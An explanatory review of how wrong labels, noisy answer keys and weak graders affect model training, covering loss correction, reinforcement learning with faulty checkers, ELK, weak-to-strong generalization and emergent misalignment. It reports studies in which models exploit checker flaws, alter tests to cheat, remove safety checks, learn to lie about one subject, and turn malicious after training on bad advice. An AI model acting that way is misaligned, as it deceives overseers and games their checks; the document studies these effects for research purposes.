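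For a claim labelled "false", the two losses and the two error rates swap places. With both rates at 30%, the corrected loss for a "true" label is 1.75 ℓ(true) − 0.75 ℓ(false). Annotators label a true claim "true" 70% of the time and "false" 30%, and averaging the corrected losses in those proportions gives exactly ℓ(true). The errors cancel on average, so with enough data the model learns what it would have learned from clean labels. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) proves a similar result for other loss functions.

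The correction needs more data as the error rates rise. At error rates of 45%, the multipliers grow from 1.75 and 0.75 to 5.5 and 4.5, so chance errors in a few labels can greatly change the result.

A developer must also know both error rates, and each rate must be the same for every question with the same true answer. *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) shows how to estimate the rates from the noisy data, but the method requires knowing how common each answer is and how clearly the data separate the two answers. The usual alternative is to have experts check a sample of labels, which is impossible if nobody knows the answers. The requirement that each rate stay the same across questions is even harder to meet, because annotators make more mistakes on some subjects than on others.

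### Five votes

Developers often ask several annotators the same question and take the majority answer. If five annotators answer a yes/no question independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

If each is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives 0.32, so the vote is worse than a single annotator.

Average accuracy can hide both cases. Suppose each annotator is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half, or 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of five annotators is right on 99.9% of the easy questions and 41% of the hard ones, which is still about 70% overall. Adding more annotators lowers the overall accuracy toward 50%, because the vote approaches 100% accuracy on the easy questions and zero on the hard ones.

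Annotators who don't know an answer can easily do worse than chance. Slips in labelling happen at different moments and in different directions, but people who don't know an answer rely on the same clues, such as which town they have heard of, and often on the same mistaken websites. Someone who has never heard of Punta Gorda can't pick it by chance, and many such people will pick Belmopan.

Models used as annotators share errors too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites a finding that nine leading models acting as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

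### Judging annotators by agreement

In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each annotator's accuracy without an answer key. Their method takes the majority answers as a first guess at the truth and measures how often each annotator agrees with them. It then gives more accurate annotators more weight, updates the answers, and repeats until nothing changes. If errors are independent, an annotator with accuracy *c* should get a weight of ln[*c*/(1 − *c*)]. One annotator who is right 90% of the time then outvotes five who are right 60% of the time, since 2.20 is more than 5 × 0.41.

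When annotators share errors, a procedure that estimates their accuracy from their agreement can rate the least accurate ones highest. Suppose four annotators always name a district's largest town as its capital, while a fifth looks up the capital. If the largest town is the capital in 60 of 100 districts, the fifth annotator agrees with the others 60 times. The procedure then rates the four as always right and the fifth as right 60% of the time, when the reverse is true.

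*Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in methods that combine rough labelling rules. If the rules depend on each other in unknown ways, labels that a method gives a probability above 90% might be right only 60% of the time. The paper's method reports a range for each label's probability to expose such cases, but it still starts from estimates of how often each rule errs.

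The approach can work if the sources differ enough. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) used it to find wrong answers in benchmarks that ask models to turn questions into SQL database queries. They chose four models from different companies to reduce shared errors. On 298 tasks that people had checked, their system scored 0.919 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, compared with 0.890 for a plain majority vote. They calculate that if each model is right 65% of the time and errs independently, all four will agree on a wrong answer at most 1.5% of the time. If the models always made the same mistakes, the figure would be 35%.

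### Patterns first, memorising later

In image recognition experiments in 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that large neural networks can fit completely arbitrary labels, so they can memorise errors. Arpit and colleagues (2017) found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains that wrong labels pull the network in inconsistent directions early in training, so their effects partly cancel, while correct labels for the same class reinforce each other.

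Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network still recognised more than 90% of test digits, because the correct label remained the most common one for each digit. With ten digits, about ten of every 100 random labels are right by chance, so images of each digit have about 11 correct labels for every ten of any particular wrong one. The network needs much more data to detect so small a lead.

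Two things limit how far this applies to annotators who lack knowledge. First, errors that annotators share form a pattern, so a network should learn them early, along with the truth. A strong model trained by a weaker supervisor may likewise copy the supervisor's mistakes if they are regular enough. Second, errors cancel out only when there are many examples of the same thing. A training set may contain thousands of similar sevens but mention the capital of Toledo District only once, and if that label is wrong, no other label corrects it. A model can therefore learn to add or to judge the tone of a review from labels with many random errors, but it can learn an isolated fact only if the annotator labeled it correctly.

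Tests on language models, mostly on classification, are consistent with this. According to *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), Li and Sen compared wrong labels with grammatical mistakes and typos across three model families and three tasks, and wrong labels did the most damage.

*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) studies small models that learn to find names in text from labels written by larger models. Its method treats missed names and misclassified names as separate kinds of error. The method worked best when it matched the annotating model's mix of errors. That mix differed from model to model, and measuring it required a small set of clean labels.

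### What a wrong answer key rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model never sees the answer key. It typically writes a group of answers to each question, and a checker gives 1 to those that match the key and 0 to the rest. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If the key is wrong and no answer matches it, every answer scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. If some answers match it, training makes those wrong answers more likely.

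Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an equivalent of the one-half threshold for rewards:

*J* = 1 − (share of right answers the checker rejects) − (share of wrong answers it accepts).

If the checker gives the wrong verdict at a rate *r* in both directions, *J* is 1 − 2*r*, the same factor as before. In Gupta and Joshi's mathematical model, if *J* is above zero, errors only slow learning down, and accuracy eventually reaches the same level as with perfect rewards. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, accuracy falls. Their experiments on Python tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model showed the same change at *J* = 0. But real training is finite, and they report an accuracy of 20.8 with perfect rewards, compared with 14.6 to 16.0 at *J* = 0.3.

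The formula also suggests that the effect of a wrong key depends on which wrong answer it contains. A wrong key rejects every right answer and accepts a wrong one only if it matches the key. Suppose half of the keys are wrong. If 1% of the model's wrong answers to those questions match the key, the average *J* is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.01, or about 0.5. If 60% match, *J* drops to 0.2. With 70% of the keys wrong and the same 60% matching, *J* is −0.12. This is only a rough guide because it averages over questions, but it implies that annotators do the most harm when they share the model's misconceptions.

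When a model is trained on its own majority answers, the rewards can be much more accurate than the labels. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers did not match the wrong majority and so correctly went unrewarded. That can change as the model's answers become more uniform. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that accuracy under such training first rose and then collapsed, as the labels became less accurate and the model kept reinforcing its own errors. When the researchers left out the wrong labels, training remained stable.

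### The dispute over noisy rewards

Several studies concluded that reinforcement learning barely needs correct rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and inverted all the rewards in randomly chosen groups of answers. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average test reward stayed within one point of the 89.0% it reached with correct rewards, and with 30% it fell by two points. Because they repeated each setting only a few times, the true loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards on 40% of maths questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were inverted.

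Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, not far short of the 29.1 points it gained with correct rewards. Training the model on a set of answers that were supposedly all wrong produced a similar gain.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked that set. In a random sample of 20 "wrong" answers, eight were right. Some questions had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. With the help of GPT-5 Pro, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the set, leaving 12,769 questions with wrong answers. A model trained on these scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a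 box. Training on random numbers as answers left the model worse than before training.

These wrong answers were the model's own earlier mistakes, so it could easily reproduce them. Its average reward was 149% higher than on correct answers, and its answers became shorter and less varied.

The two sides' results are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Zhu and Kang found a loss of nine points from wrong answers, and they say Shao and colleagues had reported a loss of up to five. When only 10% of the answers were wrong, Zhu and Kang measured an average loss of 1.5 points. The two sides differ more in the kind of error they studied. Errors in an answer key stay the same on every pass through the data. Plesner and colleagues instead drew new random errors each time the model saw a question, so the next pass could undo the damage, and they say their experiments do not cover persistent blind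 spots.

Zhu and Kang also tested a method that corrects rewards for known error rates, much as Natarajan's loss does for labels. It did not help consistently, even though they gave it the true rates. The method assumes that errors occur at random across questions, but the errors here depended on the question.

Researchers still dispute why Qwen models gain from random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to MATH-500 questions that the model had memorised during pretraining. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each question, completed 54.6% of the questions, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. On new questions, only correct rewards helped reliably. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation, and Gupta and Joshi note that some models outside the Qwen family have improved too.

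In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that a model's tolerance for wrong labels depends on what it learned in pretraining. They replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models coped with up to 70% wrong answers in maths and science, but got worse at 50% on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. Llama also got worse at 50% in maths, though its training rewards stayed high, which suggests that it was memorising the wrong answers. The researchers kept only questions that each model could already solve at least once in 16 attempts, so their results provide little evidence about questions beyond a model's knowledge.

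### Errors a model can learn to exploit

Some systematic errors reward a way of answering instead of one particular answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied these by adding faults to a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors only delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format also only delayed it, because the model learned to avoid that format.

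Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word, still did most of the arithmetic correctly, and stopped improving at 64.3% accuracy. When the word was "python", the model wrote programs and made up their output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The error rate at the start of training did not predict which outcome would occur.

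Human graders could have the same effect if they tend to approve answers that look expert. But a model does not exploit every flaw in the grading. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines real programming tests that sometimes pass faulty code. Close to half of the undeserved rewards went to code with real bugs, yet training did not make such code more common.

### Letting the model correct the key

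If a model is right more often than its labels, its own answers may reveal which labels are wrong. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that early in training, a model improved almost as fast on questions with wrong labels as on questions with correct ones, because the skills it learned from the correctly labeled questions carried over. Their method replaces a label with the model's majority answer if that answer has stayed the same over time and become steadily more common.

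They tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base with 800 maths problems, replacing some answer keys with strings the model would almost never write. Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on six maths tests.

| Wrong keys | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy with corrected keys |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% |

The method also helped when the wrong keys were the model's own answers. But its theory assumes that the model initially assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one in the key. If the annotators and the model make the same mistake, the majority answer will repeat it.

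### How often expert answer keys are wrong

Even answer keys written by experts can contain many errors. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that specialists wrote to test leading models. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues had outside experts review the whole exam with help from models. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. Some revisions changed only the explanation, so not every revised question had a wrong answer. Among the maths questions that did not pass the first review, 36.8% had a wrong answer.

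One question was how often a language model would accept words drafted by an identical copy of itself. The intended answer was the theoretical rate, which is exactly 100%. The answer key, in a mistake only a specialist would make, gave a lower rate because different chip routines produce tiny numerical differences.

The corrections raised the scores of seven leading models by about 8 to 12 points. On questions whose text or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. Part of that gain could come from the reviewers having seen models' answers, which they may have favored.

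The way questions are selected for such exams partly explains the error rate. The organisers kept questions that leading models had failed, and a model is marked wrong on almost every question with a wrong key. Suppose 5% of submitted keys are wrong and models correctly answer 80% of the other questions. Discarding every question the models get right leaves 5 questions with wrong keys for every 19 with correct ones, so 21% of the remaining keys are wrong. Developers who select hard problems for reinforcement learning risk concentrating wrong keys in the same way, and a wrong key also distorts any reward for abstaining.

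BIRD is a widely used collection of questions with SQL queries as answers. Zhu and Kang corrected 600 of its training examples by hand and found errors in 372 of them, or 62%. Five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters did 5.7 to 12.1 points better when trained on the corrected examples. The errors were ordinary human mistakes, so this is the best evidence here of how much annotators' errors harm training. Zhou and colleagues estimate that 37% of the separate questions researchers use to test models have errors. Earlier audits of BIRD and a similar collection, Spider, found error rates from 7% to over 50%, depending on what they counted as an error.

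A second expert does not necessarily catch the first one's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found 68 errors in a random sample of 200 BIRD test questions. In 2025, the BIRD team had five doctoral students and industry engineers lead a review of these questions, and 47 of the 68 errors remained afterward. Reviewers will tend to miss the original annotators' mistakes if the same questions confuse both groups.

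Making annotators show their work seems to help more. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), mathematicians had to write a full solution to each question they submitted, which in several cases exposed a mistake in their own answer. Many also revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after reading models' replies. This works when a contributor can recognise the right answer on seeing it. Zhai and colleagues left their 689 questions unsettled because experts disagreed, or because an answer required outside sources or knowledge that their reviewers did not have.

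## When the model knows more than the annotator

When annotators answer "Belmopan" to a question that the model could have correctly answered "Punta Gorda", the model can lower its training loss by learning what annotators believe.

### Two policies that fit the same labels

A policy here is a rule for turning questions into answers. A truth-reporting policy gives the answer that the model's own information best supports, while an annotator-imitating policy gives the answer an annotator would have written. Where annotators are right and the model knows the answer, both policies give the same answer, so training on those labels can't favour one over the other. Where annotators are wrong, the policies give different answers, and training on every such label favours imitation.

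Suppose annotators answer 2% of yes/no questions wrongly and the model knows every correct answer. The truth-reporting policy does best by always giving the correct answer a probability of 98%, for an average loss of −0.98 ln 0.98 − 0.02 ln 0.02, or about 0.098. If the mistakes follow a pattern the model can recognise, such as a popular misconception, the imitating policy can predict every label and bring the loss down to zero, so imitation has an advantage even when such mistakes are rare. If the mistakes are random misclicks, neither policy can predict them and imitation has no advantage.

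A model does not have to follow the same policy on every subject. It might report the truth about geography, where its annotators made few mistakes, and repeat their beliefs about medicine.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes the best-known argument that training may favour imitation. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, works out what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. Another, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to judge.

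A thief might fool the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. A reporter that translates the predictor's information into human terms will answer that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator. Another reporter, which they call the human simulator, works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and answers that the diamond is safe.

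If people make any systematic mistake in the training cases, the human simulator can copy it and achieve a lower loss than the other reporter. But Christiano and colleagues are more worried about the case where the labels are perfect. Both reporters then have the same loss, and which one training produces depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

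They consider several ways to shift that bias towards the translator. Developers could penalise complexity, since a simulator must contain a model of how people reason, while a translator needs only something like a dictionary. This fails if the predictor represents the world very differently from people, for example in terms of atoms, because the dictionary could then be longer than the model of a person. Developers could also penalise computation, since the translator can reuse the predictor's computations. This fails if the training questions are so easy that simulating a person's reasoning about them takes little computation.

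The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses that state as a random seed to pick one of the situations compatible with the footage, then describes it.

These counterexamples don't establish how likely a real model is to imitate its annotators. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that will still work on systems far more capable than today's. They also find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly.

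One reasonable objection is that a lower loss doesn't guarantee that training will find a solution. Training strengthens computations that are already present or easy to build, and a pretrained model may have a better-developed representation of what is true than of what a particular group of annotators thinks. But pretraining also teaches the model to predict what people write, mistakes included, so it may be more practised at predicting what a person would say than at working out what is true.

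Christiano and colleagues also think that developers can tolerate some errors. They suggest penalising an answer only if a person confidently judges it worse than an alternative, so that labels given in doubt do no harm. This would help when an annotator knows they don't know the capital of Toledo, but not when they are sure it is Belmopan. They add that if a reporter needs only 10,000 examples, training can clearly tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. Ordinary annotators make errors far more often than that, as the error rates in expert-written answer keys show.

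### An evaluator with a blind spot for fruit

In *Tall Tales at Different Scales* (2023), Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues tested what models learn from systematic labeling mistakes. They took MultiRC, a set of questions about short passages of text, and had GPT-4 write similar questions about fruit. They then fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B to judge whether an answer was true. They trained one copy on correct labels, and for the other they reversed the labels on all the fruit questions.

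They used the biased judge to train models ranging from the small GPT-Neo family to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some models were trained by supervised fine-tuning on answers the judge had accepted, and others by reinforcement learning, with the judge's estimated probability of truth as the reward. Each training set had about 2,600 examples, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were about fruit. The unbiased judge then graded the models' answers to about 2,800 new questions, half of them about fruit.

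Larger models were better at giving false answers only about fruit, and they needed fewer fruit questions to learn this. By the biased judge's standards, GPT-3.5 Turbo did about equally well whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the training questions were about fruit, while GPT-Neo 2.7B did much better with 75% than with 25%.

When every training question was about fruit, the models also gave false answers on other subjects. Only 13.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and 14.8% of Llama 2 7B's were true. Putting two correctly answered questions in the prompt, neither about fruit, raised these figures to 26.6% and 47.7%, so Llama in particular could evidently still produce many of the right answers. When the researchers asked "Are you sure?", the GPT-3.5 Turbo model trained only on fruit tended to confirm falsehoods and retract truths on every subject, although its training had included no such follow-up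 questions.

Hofstätter and colleagues conclude that their models often lie, meaning that what the models say differs from what they believe. The researchers infer belief from behaviour, mainly by changing the passage. If a model contradicts every version of the passage, they say that it accepts what the passage states but asserts something else.

A model that has learned to say the opposite of any passage about fruit would pass this test. It has to find the true answer to reverse it, so the test shows that the model uses the truth, but not whether it has a belief about apples. The researchers' example is also muddled. The passage stated that apples have high potassium, and the question was whether they have low potassium. The model correctly answered "No", but then added that apples are not a good source of potassium, which contradicts the passage.

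If changing the passage doesn't change the model's answer, Hofstätter and colleagues look at the model's choices instead. One model called bananas green whether the passage described them as yellow or green. When asked what to paint with a girl whose favourite colour is yellow, it chose an apple over a banana. When asked what would add a splash of yellow to a still life, it chose the banana. The researchers treat the second choice as a sign of lying, but the two choices together fit at least as well with the model having no settled belief about the colour of bananas. They describe their evidence of lying as anecdotal and don't report how often it occurs.

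The finding that models learn where their evaluator is wrong depends on an unusually regular error, but not on any of the above. The judge learned to reverse the truth about a whole subject, and the right answer was always in the passage the model was given. By contrast, annotators' mistakes about medicine or history are scattered among correct answers, and the model has to recall the truth from pretraining.

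### A weaker model in the annotator's place

To study supervision by people who know less than the model, researchers need questions whose answers they can check. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by replacing the human annotator with a small model. They fine-tuned the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the strong student, on those imperfect labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, as a ceiling on performance.

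Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The student models almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely.

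| Task | Share of the gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes/no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

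The poor result on preferences matters most for training assistants, because a reward model's job is to predict preferences. The preference task is also an odd test of whether a model can surpass people, because the "correct" labels were human judgements.

### Why students surpass their supervisors, and when they copy them

Burns and colleagues suggest that the student model already has most of the ability it needs. A large pretrained model can tell a positive review from a negative one before any fine-tuning, so the labels only have to indicate that this is the distinction to make. Consistent with this, on many of the language tasks the largest models did about as well with five solved examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning on correct labels.

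The supervisor's mistakes also seem to be harder to learn than the truth. Larger students had more capacity to memorise those mistakes, but agreed with them less often than smaller students did. The students still copied many of them. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes/no questions, and the student repeats 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The student is right 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75% of the time, more often than the supervisor. But it agrees with the supervisor on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 81% of questions, more than it gets right. Burns and colleagues found similarly high agreement on every task, often well above the supervisor's accuracy.

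The student copies its supervisor more closely as training continues. Given unlimited examples, a student that simply fits the labels should match its supervisor exactly, with a PGR of zero. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often peaked and began to fall before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the peak would have raised the PGR on the language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

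Burns and colleagues reduced copying by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term rewards confident misconceptions as well as knowledge, so it should help most where the student's initial answers are usually right.

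Human supervisors may be harder to surpass than small models. As Burns and colleagues acknowledge, their students may not have learned in pretraining how small models make mistakes, whereas future models will probably have learned in detail how people make them. The students were also pretrained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, and knowledge that no person has may be harder to draw out.

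### Near-complete recovery in the laboratory, little in production

Later theory mostly supports the advice to stop early. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how well a student can perform, and concludes that the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated and that the student should not train for too long. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) shows that, in a simplified network that can be solved mathematically, a student picks up the simpler components of the teacher's answers while the rest hardly change. Stopping at that point keeps out many of the teacher's mistakes, but it would not keep out a simple one, such as the belief that the best-known town is always the capital.

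Early stopping is probably not the whole explanation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points out that other theories rely on a student with more capacity than its teacher or with stronger constraints against complicated solutions. It analyses a student with neither advantage and finds that the number of examples the teacher labels matters.

Some newer methods avoid copying the supervisor's answers altogether. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that direct imitation drags a strong student down towards the weaker model's level. It compares two weak models, one better at the task than the other, and passes on the difference between them. *Allspark* (2026) describes a related method that scores the student's answers by how much reinforcement learning changed the weak model's probability of giving them:

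reward = ln(probability after training / probability before training).

If training doubled the weak model's probability of giving an answer, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. Such methods need two versions of the supervisor, one better than the other, which developers can produce for a model but hardly for a human annotator.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports the highest performance gap recovered (PGR) so far. The project gave the problem to AI agents. The supervisor and student were small Qwen models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and the task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days.

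One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a signal that favored the same answer when the two answers swapped places. It then gave more weight to the supervisor's labels that agreed with this signal. The method draws on knowledge already in the student, as an overseer who knows less than the model would want to do.

The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. Nobody could compute that score for questions whose answers are unknown. The researchers also tried two of the methods on mathematics and code. One worked on both, while the other failed on code because it relied on the student's unaided answers, which were poor there. When they adapted a method with a PGR of 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training, it gained half a point, which is within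 the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not found a good way to elicit the larger model's own preferences.

### A supervisor's accuracy is not its value

If several annotators or models are available, it seems natural to learn from the most accurate one. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that this can be the wrong choice, because a student passes on only the part of a supervisor's error that it is able to reproduce. For the simplest kind of student they consider,

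student's error = *A* + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can reproduce,

where *A* is the error the student would make even with correct labels. All errors here are average squared errors.

Suppose *A* is 1. If one supervisor has an error of 6 and the student can reproduce only 1 of it, the student's error is 2. If a second supervisor has an error of 3 and the student can reproduce all of it, the student's error is 4, so the less accurate supervisor produces the better student. In Li and Cai's own example, the supervisors' average error is 5 in both of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

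Applied to people, the result suggests that a careless annotator who makes scattered mistakes could be more useful than a careful one with a misconception that the model can easily express. It also limits what developers can learn from disagreements between annotators. Li and Cai construct two situations in which each supervisor's labels stay the same but the true answers differ, which reverses the best weighting of the supervisors. Developers can't distinguish these situations by analyzing the labels alone, but they can with a set of verified answers. The number of answers needed depends on the number of candidate supervisors, not on the size of the student.

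The proofs cover squared loss and students whose answers change in direct proportion to their labels. They apply to a simple classifier on top of a frozen network, but not to ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments use artificial data. In one, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when errors had a strong structure and 0.70 when they did not. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy and value to the student diverge in practice.

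### Wrong answers in one field, malice in another

Training on wrong answers can also change how a model behaves in unrelated situations. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and it began to give malicious replies to questions that had nothing to do with coding. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and gave them 44 unrelated prompts. They counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or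 unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The correct answers had no such effect. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which could be a concern because annotators tend to miss subtle errors. However, part of the difference may come from the scoring. Models trained on obviously wrong answers more often gave absurd or satirical replies, which the researchers classed as incoherent and replaced with new samples.

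Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause inside the model. This tool separates a network's activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable themes. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious replies, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. They propose that a model learns to portray many kinds of character in pretraining. On this account, portraying a character who gives bad advice makes the wrong labels more probable, so training on those labels makes the model more likely to adopt that character, including the rest of its behaviour.

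On this account, wrong labels can be consistent with a model that writes what an ill-intentioned person would write, rather than one that reports the truth or imitates a sincere annotator.

Papers disagree about how widely this happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but says the reason such narrow training has such broad effects is still unsettled. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as consistent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also reports that models master the training task before they become misaligned, and that in most cases stopping training early avoids the misalignment and keeps over 90% of the performance on that task.

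### Would honest mistakes do the same?

The wrong advice in these experiments came from a model told to get things wrong, whereas annotators try to be right and their errors are usually mixed with correct answers. Wang and colleagues therefore varied the share of wrong answers. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were subtly wrong for health advice, and 75% for code. The feature linked to disreputable characters became more active at only 5%. Annotators working beyond their knowledge could get a quarter of their answers wrong, so the proportion alone does not rule out an effect.

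The researchers also trained GPT-4o on real human mistakes, including about 5,000 poor answers to maths questions and 6,000 functions with security flaws from public code. Some models gave misaligned replies, but the same models also produced garbled text. Once the researchers excluded models above a set level of incoherence, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. Correct human data had nearly the same effect as flawed data, and neither strongly activated the feature that bad advice had activated.

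This is the best direct evidence that honest mistakes do not make a model malicious. It covers maths and code but not health or legal advice, where annotators are likely to share misconceptions. Wang and colleagues say they cannot rule out the effect for other human data.

Honest mistakes may be safer to train on than deliberate ones. Someone who answers easy questions correctly and hard ones wrongly looks uninformed, while someone who gives subtly wrong answers to everything, even common-knowledge questions, seems to know the truth and be withholding it. If training brings out whichever character best explains the labels, ordinary annotator errors should favour a fallible person over a harmful one. Nobody has tested this by holding the error rate constant and changing only which questions are mislabelled.

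Correct data also seems to reverse the effect easily. In a model trained on insecure code, about 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of misaligned replies to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

Unintended errors in supervision can cause harm that a test for malice doesn't detect. Wang and colleagues trained a model from the o3-mini family on programming tasks with a grader that didn't detect when the model altered the tests for its code. By the end of training, the model was cheating about 80% of the time. It gave no malicious replies to the 44 prompts used to test for malice, but it became more likely to state answers that it could only have obtained with tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that stood in the way of its task.

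## When the people grading answers cannot check them

Reinforcement learning can reduce fabrication, as Goldberg and Schulman proposed, only if whoever assigns the scores can tell that made-up answers are wrong.

According to The Decoder, Schulman said in his 2023 talk that annotators may lack the information to verify a statement, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". Long answers are harder to check because they often mix true and false claims or contain a single error in 100 lines of code. Schulman also said that a reward model trained on rankings doesn't usefully indicate how much more correct one answer is than another.

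### What a grader's mistakes reward

Suppose a grader approves 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If a model guesses a district's capital with a 10% chance of being right, the grader approves the guess 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17% of the time. A grader who knows less, and approves 65% of wrong answers but still 80% of right ones, approves the same guess 66.5% of the time.

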